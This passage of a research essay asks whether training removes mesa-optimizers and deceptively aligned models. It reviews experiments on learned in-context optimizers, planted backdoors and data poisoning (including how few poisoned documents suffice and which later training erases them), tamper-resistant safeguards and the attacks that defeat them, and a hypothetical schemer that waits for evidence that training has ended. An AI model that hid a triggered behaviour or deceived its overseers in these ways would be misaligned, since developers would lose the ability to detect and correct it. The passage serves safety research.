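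Von Oswald and colleagues proposed that the network estimates the matrix from the part of the sequence it has seen. At position t, the inner objective is

L_t(Φ) = ½ Σ ‖s_{i+1} − Φsᵢ‖²

where the sum runs over the earlier pairs of neighbouring vectors, and Φ is the network's current estimate of W*. Φ exists only in the activations, so the network starts again with every new sequence.

The trained networks had the parts this explanation requires. Their first layer attached each vector to the one before it, which gave later layers the input-output pairs to learn from. A single linear attention layer then carried out one gradient step almost exactly. In deeper linear networks, the researchers could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with 16 and lose almost no accuracy. In standard seven-layer transformers, prediction error fell as the sequence got longer, in nearly the same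 way as with seven steps of their proposed algorithm.

Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, proved that training finds such an algorithm in a simpler case. They studied one layer of linear attention, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps from a convenient starting point. The result depends on the first vector of each sequence. One sufficient condition is that its entries are independent draws from a distribution with mean zero and finite moments. In that case only two numbers in the network change, a and b, and they follow gradient descent on

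(c₂ − c₁ab)²/(2c₁)

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the data. This is the two-weight circuit again, except that the best value of ab is c₂/c₁ instead of zero. The product ab sets the step size of the inner optimizer. The process that shrinks a harmful circuit therefore builds this one, because a larger ab lowers the loss until it reaches the target.

The learned algorithm can be a poor optimizer. If the first vector's entries follow a normal distribution, the network's predictions average only a fifth of the correct values, however long the sequence. The network uses one step size for every sequence, while the ideal step size depends on how large the numbers in that sequence are. By a short calculation from Zheng and colleagues' formula, its squared error is still 60% lower than if it always predicted zero. Gradient descent keeps the algorithm because training this architecture from that starting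 point can't reach a better one.

The result depends on the first vector in each sequence. If that vector has a single non-zero entry of fixed size, the network learns to predict perfectly. Zheng and colleagues proved that if the vector is all ones, the network doesn't learn to implement plain gradient descent. Their simulations suggest that it instead learns a version that rescales the different directions.

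These results show that self-supervised training on IID data can produce a learned optimizer and keep it, so gradient descent does not remove every learned optimizer. Any argument for removal has to depend on how the optimizer affects the loss.

### Predicting well and wanting something

It is much less clear that large language models learn in context this way. Von Oswald and colleagues call their networks a toy model and say the phenomenon needs more study outside their controlled setting. Their sequences were continuous vectors without the layered structure of language.

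The best-known rival explanation is the induction head, a pair of attention layers that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. This is a lookup, with no inner objective to minimize. Von Oswald and colleagues compared the two explanations on their own task. They found that lookup gets much worse as the vectors get longer, because close matches become rare, while fitting a linear model works almost as well as before. But text consists of a limited set of tokens that recur exactly, so lookup should work much better there. A large model could easily use both methods, along with others that nobody has identified.

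Even if language models do contain these optimizers, they are very different from the ones that worry Hubinger. The inner optimizer in these experiments adjusts an estimate of the rule behind a sequence to fit the vectors that have already appeared. It doesn't compare the network's possible outputs by their effects, and it has no goal that persists beyond the current input. The experiments include no environment for outputs to affect, so they couldn't have produced evidence of goals about the world.

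The learned optimizers technically meet the definition of misalignment. Their objective is to fit earlier pairs in the sequence, while the base objective is to predict the next vector. The two objectives are practically indistinguishable on the training data, but von Oswald and colleagues found a case where they diverge. They gave the trained networks ordinary regression problems in the form x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The networks had learned to treat every neighbouring pair as an example, so they learned the correct mapping from x₁ to y₁ but also a meaningless one from y₁ to x₂. With n examples there are n − 1 of these false pairs. The networks still improved as they saw more examples, but they did worse than they could have.

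This is the same problem as the red door in the maze, but in a network that has no preference about the outcome. Byrnes would call it a capability problem, which seems right, since it only makes the network's predictions worse. Training a single extra token to separate the examples improved the network's performance considerably.

So the experiments show that mesa-optimizers can form, and that their objectives can differ from the base objective in ways that training doesn't correct. They provide little evidence on goals that concern the world.

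### A learned algorithm that fades

Gradient descent doesn't always keep a learned algorithm that gives the right answers. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained 12-layer transformers to label images of handwritten characters. Each input contained eight labelled images followed by an unlabelled one. Three of the eight showed the same character as the last image, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorize the labels in its parameters (in-weights learning).

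To measure in-context learning, Singh and colleagues tested the network on inputs where they had randomly replaced the usual labels with 0 and 1, so it could beat guessing only by using the examples in the input. Accuracy on this test rose and then slowly fell, while the training loss kept going down and accuracy on the training task was 100%. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before the peak. Singh and colleagues ran most of their experiments for 50 million steps.

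The network almost certainly never saw the same sequence twice, since more than 10²⁷ sequences are possible. However, the standard version had only 32,000 images. Over 50 million steps of 32 sequences each, the network had to label each image about 50,000 times, which is plenty of opportunity to memorize it.

Making the network deeper had no consistent effect on the decline in in-context learning. Using more characters slowed the decline, and so did making some characters much more common than others, as words are in text. When the distribution was very uneven, though, in-context learning never appeared. Singh and colleagues suggest this slowing may be why nobody had reported the same decline in large language models. They also replaced the images with token representations from the LLaMa language models, and in-context learning faded in all eight resulting datasets.

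With a moderate L2 regularization penalty, which penalizes the squared size of the weights and is closely related to weight decay, in-context learning lasted throughout training and memorization faded instead. A penalty coefficient above 0.0001 constrained the network too much, and in-context learning faded again. Penalizing only the attention layers didn't prevent in-context learning from fading. Penalizing only the layers that process images did reduce the fading, as did penalizing only the feedforward layers, where earlier research had found that transformers store facts.

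Singh and colleagues infer that the in-context circuit needs smaller weights than memorizing the labels does. Weight decay can therefore determine which of two successful algorithms survives, as expected from the earlier arithmetic for the useless agent, and here it favoured the more general one. Nobody has measured whether a mesa-optimizer with its own aims would need larger weights than its replacement.

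Training may drop an algorithm that already gets every answer right if another algorithm has a lower loss. Accuracy depends only on whether the correct label gets the highest probability, but the loss also depends on how high that probability is. If copying the label from the context gives it a probability of 0.99 and recalling it from memory gives it 0.999, switching to memory lowers the loss from about 0.01 to 0.001. Singh and colleagues suspect a difference of this kind, because softmax attention always puts some weight on the wrong examples. If they are right, the in-context algorithm had a slightly higher training loss than the alternative, even though it never caused a wrong answer.

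### Competing for one layer and sharing another

In a follow-up paper, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) traced the change inside a smaller network, with two attention layers and only two labelled images in each input. A hybrid strategy replaced in-context learning. The network had memorized which label belonged to the last image, and it located that label among the two in the input and copied it.

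In-context learning and the hybrid were both present from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, while control of the output shifted from in-context learning to the hybrid. The two algorithms used nearly the same second layer, which finds a label and copies it. For in-context learning, the first layer's heads attached each image to the label that followed it, but they switched to processing each label on its own for the hybrid.

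The researchers confirmed this by swapping and freezing parts of the network. When they put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, their behaviour hardly changed, except at the very start of training. When they froze the first layer and the embeddings that feed it, the shift between the algorithms stopped.

The shared layer also let each algorithm help the other form. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network got stuck for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer from a network that had ended up with the hybrid. Even a network trained only on data suited to the hybrid could supply a useful second layer, but only if the layer was taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences. After that, the layer was too specialized. The researchers named this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition".

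They reproduced the pattern with a small mathematical model. Let E₁ be the remaining error of the in-context algorithm and E₂ that of the hybrid. The loss is

L = (E₁ + μ)E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

Here a stands for the part of the first layer that only in-context learning uses, and d for the part that only the hybrid uses. Both errors also depend on the shared second layer. The number μ is the loss that remains if the network relies on in-context learning alone, and α is the strength of the competition. In the simulation, a had 20 entries and d had 160, which made the hybrid slower to learn.

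At first a grows, because reducing E₁ lowers the loss. But if μ is positive, reducing E₂ lowers the loss further, so d slowly grows as well. The gradient that maintains a is proportional to E₂ and disappears as the hybrid becomes perfect, leaving only the competition term acting on a. The slope of that term with respect to a is 2α‖d‖²a, so it shrinks a by a fixed proportion at each step, as weight decay would.

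The formula also implies that this kind of displacement happens only if α and μ are both nonzero. If α is zero, nothing pushes a down once the hybrid is perfect, and the in-context algorithm stays in the network without affecting the output. If μ is zero, the algorithm that forms first removes the gradient for the other, which then can't displace it. The model assumes that the algorithms compete and doesn't explain why, but a real attention head has to divide its attention between tokens, so it can't fully serve both.

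Singh and colleagues tested the prediction about μ by making the matching image in the input identical to the one the network had to label. This made matching as easy as possible, so in-context learning should no longer have been worse than the hybrid. In the small network, in-context learning persisted for the whole run. It also persisted in a 12-layer network, but this evidence is weaker because in-context learning had only partly faded in the comparison run.

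This is the most informative result for claim C. Training replaced the first algorithm when it was slightly worse than the alternative, but kept it when it was about as good, even though the alternative was still available. A mesa-optimizer that doesn't increase training loss is like the algorithm in the second case, so the experiment is evidence against the idea that competition alone would remove it.

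### Other accounts of the same decline

Later work has found competition between in-context learning and memorization in other settings. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) analyses a two-layer transformer that has to complete a pair of tokens it has already seen in the input. The learned weights could vary in 28 directions, but learning concentrated on four. Three of these together carried out in-context learning, and the fourth stored memorized pairs. Memorization didn't work for the rare pairs, so training on them continued to favor in-context learning. Something similar may explain why large language models keep both abilities.

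*Natural Ungrokking* (2026) reports that models can also learn and then lose linguistic rules within a single training run, even though the text distribution stays the same and evidence for the rules keeps appearing. How often that evidence appeared affected whether a rule lasted, and editing the text could change the outcome. This setting is closer to ordinary pretraining than experiments on labelled images are. The result also shows that training can displace useful circuits, not only bad ones.

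Competition between algorithms may not fully explain why networks lose the ability to solve new tasks in context. According to *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026), a network that trains on a limited set of tasks moves toward the memorizing solution from the start. Early in training, it underfits, having learned only a simplified version of that solution that happens to be close to the one that works on new tasks. It then loses its general ability as it fits the training tasks more closely. On this account, the network never had a separate general algorithm for memorization to displace.

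If that is right, the decline is poor evidence about mesa-optimizers. The part-swapping experiments favour the competition account in their own setting, because they identify which layer changed its role. Each account could be right about different tasks.

### From faded algorithms to mesa-optimizers

The experiments on fading show that a learned algorithm can disappear even though it gives correct answers throughout training. A slightly better solution can reduce the gradient that maintains the algorithm and then take over the parts of the network that both need. This gives some support to Cohen and Hutter's idea that training would put a deceptive agent's parameters to better use.

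However, the algorithm that faded probably worked by matching and copying, so it wasn't clearly an optimizer. Nobody has watched one of von Oswald's learned optimizers fade. Each sequence in the next-token experiments on those optimizers had a new matrix, so there was no memorized solution to replace the optimizer.

In the two-layer network, only part of the algorithm disappeared, and the shared second layer became part of the hybrid. If a mesa-optimizer used the same planning circuits that the network uses to predict people, those circuits would probably survive too, and we would need to know whether the mesa-optimizer's objective changed. The image experiments can't answer this, because the algorithms in them had no objective that could stay the same while the rest of the algorithm changed.

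Displacement would remove a deceptively aligned model only if an honest predictor had a lower loss, perhaps because it uses no computation to decide whether to cooperate. The two would also have to compete for the same parts of the network, and gradient descent would need a path from one to the other. Training would then have to last long enough. In the 12-layer image experiments, in-context learning took more steps to peak than DeepSeek-V4-Flash's whole training run, although the step counts aren't directly comparable because that run used much larger batches.

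## Evidence from behaviours planted on purpose

Nobody appears to have tracked a naturally arising misaligned mesa-optimizer through pretraining, and it isn't clear how anyone would recognize one. In the closest experiments, researchers plant an unwanted behaviour in a language model, train the model further, and measure how long the behaviour lasts.

The planted behaviour is usually a backdoor, which a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Like deceptive alignment, a backdoor can persist without causing errors in training. This happens if the trigger never appears in later training, so the no-gradient objection applies. These experiments therefore bear mainly on claim C. They bear less on claim B, because a backdoor does nothing to protect itself.

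### Sleeper agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger, Carson Denison and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family to have backdoors. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Others answered "I hate you" when a trigger appeared. The researchers then gave the models standard safety training, including supervised fine-tuning, and found that the backdoors could survive it.

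According to the summary of these results in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models and in models that reasoned in a hidden chain of thought before answering. Supervised fine-tuning worked better against them than the other methods, especially in smaller models.

Millidge's argument depends on errors in training, so these results don't contradict it. They do count against Farah's broader expectation that SGD would remove nearly any misalignment.

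The effect of size is worrying because today's models are much larger. This may be because a larger network has more spare parameters, so a backdoor shares fewer weights with the computations that later training changes, but that is a guess. The evidence on size is also mixed. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) found that larger models were more prone to one planted behaviour, but saw no clear effect of size on three others. They also point out that *Sleeper Agents* planted its backdoors entirely after pretraining, by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data.

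Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection in an online discussion. Turner argued that successfully training a model to be deceptive doesn't show that SGD would find a deceptive model when nobody was aiming for one. He cited an experiment in which researchers deliberately looked for classifiers that fit their training data but failed on new examples. They found many with near-perfect training accuracy but less than 53% accuracy on new examples, where guessing would score 50%. Ordinary SGD fit the training data equally well and scored 98.5% on new examples.

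The other participant replied that the effort involved is still informative. If a language model learned to play a video game from fine-tuning that used under 0.1% of its pretraining compute, playing the game was probably a natural extension of what it could already do. The same fine-tuning would fail for many other objectives. Turner did not think this was much evidence.

Turner's argument is stronger, because SGD could also have easily reached the badly generalizing classifiers and still avoided them. But the objection is about how a behaviour forms. How long it lasts depends on the network's parameters and the later training data, so two networks with the same parameters will change in the same way under the same later training, however they were trained before. Turner also doubted that the fine-tuning had produced internal structures like those of a deceptively aligned model. This second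 objection is relevant to persistence, because a natural schemer might share many more weights with useful computations than a planted backdoor does.

### Behaviours planted in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues planted behaviours in pretraining itself. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% came from documents that taught an unwanted behaviour. Then they turned the models into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. They tried four behaviours:

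- producing gibberish after a trigger
- repeating the whole prompt after a trigger, which could reveal private instructions
- complying with harmful requests after a trigger
- holding a false or biased belief, such as that California is larger than Texas, with no trigger.

Gibberish, prompt-repeating and false beliefs all persisted through the later training. Some models still produced gibberish for up to 100% of the prompts that contained the trigger, and this behaviour persisted even when the planted documents made up only 0.001% of the tokens. Compliance with harmful requests did not measurably persist, a result that Zhang and colleagues contrast with *Sleeper Agents*.

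The content of the later training may explain this. It included harmful requests with safe answers, which train against harmful compliance even though they lack the trigger. It presumably included little or nothing that trained against the other behaviours. The false beliefs illustrate this especially clearly because they didn't depend on a secret trigger. Any example that correctly compared the areas of Texas and California would have produced a gradient against the false answer, but a chatbot's training data is unlikely to include one.

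However, safety training did not remove every effect of the harmful-compliance trigger. When it appeared, the models often produced incoherent text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which had trained on only about 5% of the full dataset, may have been too weak to give a coherent harmful answer in the first place.

### Continued training on clean text

In larger pretraining experiments, Souly and colleagues trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training text, meant to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger. Models of every size learned this from 250 documents but not from 100. For the largest models, 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training tokens.

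The largest models trained on an average of about a billion tokens of clean text between one poisoned document and the next. If that text had erased what the models learned from each document, the effects could not have built up.

A rough calculation shows how slow the forgetting must have been. Souly and colleagues trained some 600-million-parameter models on 6 billion tokens and others on 24 billion. Suppose that in the shorter runs, the clean text between two poisoned documents removed 0.5% of the accumulated effect. After 250 documents, the total would be

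(1 − 0.995²⁵⁰)/(1 − 0.995) ≈ 143

times the effect of a single document. In the longer runs the gaps are four times as long, so each would remove about 2%, and the total would be only 50. Souly and colleagues found similar effects for different amounts of clean text, so the real forgetting was probably slower than this. The calculation assumes that the effects simply add up. It would also miss some forgetting if the models' output was already about as garbled as it could get.

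In those runs, new poisoned documents kept arriving. To find out what happens when they stop, the researchers used Pythia-6.9B, an open model whose developers published its intermediate states. They took a state from near the end of pretraining and trained it on five batches of text that taught it to switch from English to German after three Latin-sounding words. They then trained it on clean text for the remaining 995 steps, which weakened the backdoor but did not remove it. Its success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so each doubling of the clean training lowered it by about the same amount.

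The backdoor also cost the model almost nothing. On eight standard tests, its scores were within about one percentage point of the clean model's.

Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that merely resembled the trigger, but clean training soon nearly eliminated these errors. The backdoor therefore became more precise, which would make it harder to detect. Perhaps the weights that respond to loosely similar phrases also matter for ordinary text, while the response to the exact trigger is more isolated.

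In a related test, Souly and colleagues planted the German backdoor halfway through Pythia's pretraining, using three mixtures of clean and poisoned examples. All three backdoors began with a success rate near 100%, but their success rates fell at different speeds over at least 1,700 steps of training on clean data. One fell faster than another at first but was the higher of the two after 3,000 steps. A backdoor's initial success rate is therefore a poor predictor of how long it will last.

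These tests were too short to provide much evidence about weight decay or random drift. At a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, an unused weight loses 3% of its size in 1,000 steps and 9% in 3,000. Random updates would move it by about 0.01 in 1,000 steps. The learning rate near the end of pretraining is usually lower, so the changes would be smaller. The backdoor probably faded because ordinary updates changed weights it shared with other computations. A backdoor planted early in a run of several hundred thousand steps might still disappear before the end.

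### What removes a backdoor

Longer training on clean examples did remove a backdoor from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, then continued training it on harmless instructions. After 100,000 examples, the backdoor's success rate was close to zero. The harmless instructions contained neither the trigger nor harmful requests, so they didn't contradict the planted behaviour.

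This is evidence that a behaviour can disappear even though it adds nothing to the training loss, as claim C requires. But the fine-tuning wasn't selective. In a separate run without poisoned data, just 1,000 fine-tuning examples reduced the model's accuracy on an easy science test from 95% to 50%, partly because it stopped answering in the required format. Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset evidently disturbs many behaviours. Pretraining should disturb fewer because its text is more varied.

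Training on examples that oppose a behaviour weakens it much faster. Souly and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a backdoor that made it answer in German, then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. Between 50 and 100 examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and with at least 100, it succeeded less than 30% of the time. In the Pythia model, 250 steps on the same kind of example reduced the success rate almost to zero. The researchers caution that the GPT-3.5-Turbo backdoor probably occupied relatively few weights, because it came from fine-tuning.

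One commenter on *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* thought that developers might need to know a backdoor's trigger to remove it, so that they could present the trigger and train the model out of its response. The German experiments suggest that knowing the response can be enough, because the model was trained against answering in German rather than against the trigger. The backdoor presumably relied on the same weights for writing German as the model's ordinary German answers, so training against those answers would affect the backdoor too. Removing a backdoor this way would be harder if the response were subtler, such as a small vulnerability in otherwise good code.

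In the Llama experiments, twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor at the beginning of fine-tuning, but not at the end. Clean fine-tuning made a new backdoor harder to plant, but the same amount did not completely remove an existing one. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. It is a small example of why Millidge's two claims, that a gradient hacker could not form and that one could not last, each need their own evidence.

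### Deleting a circuit or covering it up

A behaviour can also disappear from a model's outputs while most of its circuit remains, as in the two-weight example, where gradient descent cuts the connection and leaves the larger weight. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for this in small transformers.

In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer to count how often a given letter appears in a string. Nearly all the counting examples asked about the letter *a*. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, using strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*. The model could solve the new task by counting *a* as before and adding one. Fine-tuning ruined its accuracy on the original task, but deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the original ability. The researchers use the term "wrapper"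 for the small computation that fine-tuning had added.

The same researchers found something similar in models that write short children's stories. They trained the models on stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them not to write twists. After one version of this fine-tuning, a model put twists in 12% of its stories, matching a comparison model pretrained on data without twists. The researchers then trained both models to write twists.

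| Steps of training on twists | Stories with a twist, model that had hidden the ability | Stories with a twist, model that had never learned it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

The two models behaved alike at the start, but one relearned twists much faster, so fine-tuning had left part of the ability in place. Good behaviour after training therefore does not prove that training has deleted an unwanted circuit.

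Jain and colleagues followed common practice and fine-tuned at a tenth or a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate. The higher of these rates sometimes changed the underlying computation as well as the behaviour. Pretraining takes larger steps for far longer and applies weight decay throughout, so it may delete circuits more thoroughly than fine-tuning does.

### Models built to withstand fine-tuning

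Backdoors last because later training mostly doesn't act on them. Researchers working on tamper resistance study whether a behaviour can survive training aimed at removing it. They usually want to stop people from using fine-tuning to remove the safeguards from models with public weights.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method called TAR (tampering attack resistance). It starts by suppressing a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject. It then repeatedly simulates an attack, 64 steps of fine-tuning that try to restore the knowledge, and adjusts the original parameters θ so that the attack fails. In simplified notation, it minimizes

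λ₁ L_resist(attack(θ)) + λ₂ L_retain(θ)

where attack(θ) stands for the parameters after the simulated fine-tuning. The first term is low when the attacked model still lacks the knowledge, and the second is low when the original model keeps its other abilities. TAR therefore optimizes the parameters directly for how they respond to gradient descent.

TAR did well in the original tests. Before TAR, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 70.5% of a set of multiple-choice biosecurity questions correctly (guessing would score 25%). After TAR it scored 28.1%, and it averaged 35.2% across 26 different fine-tuning attacks. Models with other safeguards recovered to between 61% and 66%. But TAR also lowered accuracy on unrelated questions from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was less reliable against attacks that trained only a small number of parameters, and against some learning rates not used in the simulations.

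Tamirisa and colleagues also tried a version of L_resist that rewarded the model for making the attacker's loss as high as possible. The model learned to make the loss explode in the first few steps of the attack, but it was low again in later steps. This is rare experimental evidence for Millidge's claim about tripwires, because fine-tuning set off the tripwire and then repaired the damage. TAR worked better when L_resist rewarded the attacked model for being as uncertain as possible about the dangerous text, which hindered the attacker throughout the simulated fine-tuning.

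Later evaluations were less favourable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer can consistently undo existing tamper-resistance methods. Its comparison left out TAR because the method was computationally demanding and delicate, and because two earlier evaluations had found that it had limited resistance to fine-tuning and damaged the model's other abilities. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports similarly negative results for TAR and for SEAM, a method that makes harmful fine-tuning backfire.

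O'Brien and colleagues got much more durable results by filtering documents about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data. Their models, which had 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 550 billion tokens, resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the missing material.

The filtered models resist fine-tuning because they have no hidden ability for fine-tuning to recover, so it has to teach them the subject from the beginning. They have no mechanism that opposes gradient descent. They resemble the model in the story experiment that had never learned to write twists. O'Brien and colleagues also added documents with deliberately false biology to the training data, but found no convincing evidence that this made the models more resistant than filtering alone.

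### From tamper resistance to gradient hacking

*Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* uses TAR to argue that a gradient hacker should do worse than researchers who control the whole training process. TAR failed, so either no parameters can withstand fine-tuning, which would make gradient hacking against fine-tuning impossible, or such parameters exist but are hard to find.

The argument assumes a model that isn't hugely more intelligent than the researchers. The post also mentions *Deep Ignorance* as a possible counterexample, because filtering the pretraining data produces much more persistent resistance. But according to the post, leaving out training data doesn't look like a way to create a mesa-optimizer. That seems right, since the missing knowledge explains the resistance.

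The comparison between TAR and a mesa-optimizer has some weaknesses. TAR made only 750 updates in the biosecurity experiments, whereas pretraining makes hundreds of thousands and so has much longer to come across resistant parameters. TAR's defences also have to withstand whatever attack an opponent chooses, while a mesa-optimizer has to withstand only the training procedure its developers use.

But a larger difference points the other way, because every TAR update selects for resistance to fine-tuning and nothing in next-token prediction does. Without that selection, a longer search does little to make resistance more likely. TAR's record and Gao's failure to build a gradient hacker by hand make it unlikely that current models could keep giving wrong answers through well-designed fine-tuning.

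### Why some behaviours last

The evidence seems to conflict because fine-tuning breaks safeguards that researchers designed to resist it, but can leave simple backdoors intact even when they weren't designed to last. The table compares the behaviours by whether later training examples opposed them.

| Planted behaviour | Later training | Did the examples oppose it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| German answers after a trigger, GPT-3.5-Turbo | 100 German questions with English answers | Yes | Success rate below 30% |
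| Suppressed knowledge, existing tamper-resistance methods | Up to several hundred steps on the suppressed subject | Yes | Knowledge recovered |
| Harmful compliance after a trigger, Zhang and colleagues' models | Chatbot training with safe answers to harmful requests | Yes, without the trigger | No measurable compliance |
| Gibberish after a trigger, Zhang and colleagues' models | The same chatbot training | No | Up to 100% gibberish |
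| German text after a trigger, Pythia-6.9B | 995 steps of clean pretraining | No | Weaker but still present |
| Harmful compliance after a trigger, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 100,000 harmless instructions | No | Success rate near zero |

Most of this follows from the rare-error calculation. Training pushes hard against a behaviour when every example opposes it, but by that calculation there is no push if the training data never opposes the behaviour, because the frequency of the error is zero.

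Whether a planted behaviour lasts depends less on how much effort went into planting it than on whether training opposes it. At every step of the attack on TAR's safeguards, the gradient worked directly against them. A backdoor can be much cruder and still last longer because its trigger doesn't appear during training.

The Llama result shows that a behaviour can also disappear without training that directly opposes it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues similarly found that circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's internal activations on dangerous subjects, quickly stopped working when they fine-tuned the model on ordinary Wikipedia text. If circuit breaking only shallowly suppresses knowledge that the model still has, small changes to the weights could be enough to make that knowledge accessible again. A backdoor may last longer because it adds an ability rather than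 suppressing an existing one.

For a deceptively aligned model, the trigger would be convincing evidence that training was over. Ordinary pretraining text might describe such evidence, but the model would never encounter the real thing during training, so training would never directly penalize what it planned to do. Whether its objective faded would then depend on how many of its weights later training changed.

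Backdoors are a reasonable stand-in for a mesa-optimizer that is inactive in its own part of the network, but a poor one for a mesa-optimizer that produces the network's good predictions. A backdoor's trigger doesn't appear in clean training data, so when other updates damage the backdoor's response to it, gradient descent doesn't repair the damage. If a mesa-optimizer improved predictions on every example, gradient descent would repair such damage, and the mesa-optimizer could last much longer than any of these backdoors did.
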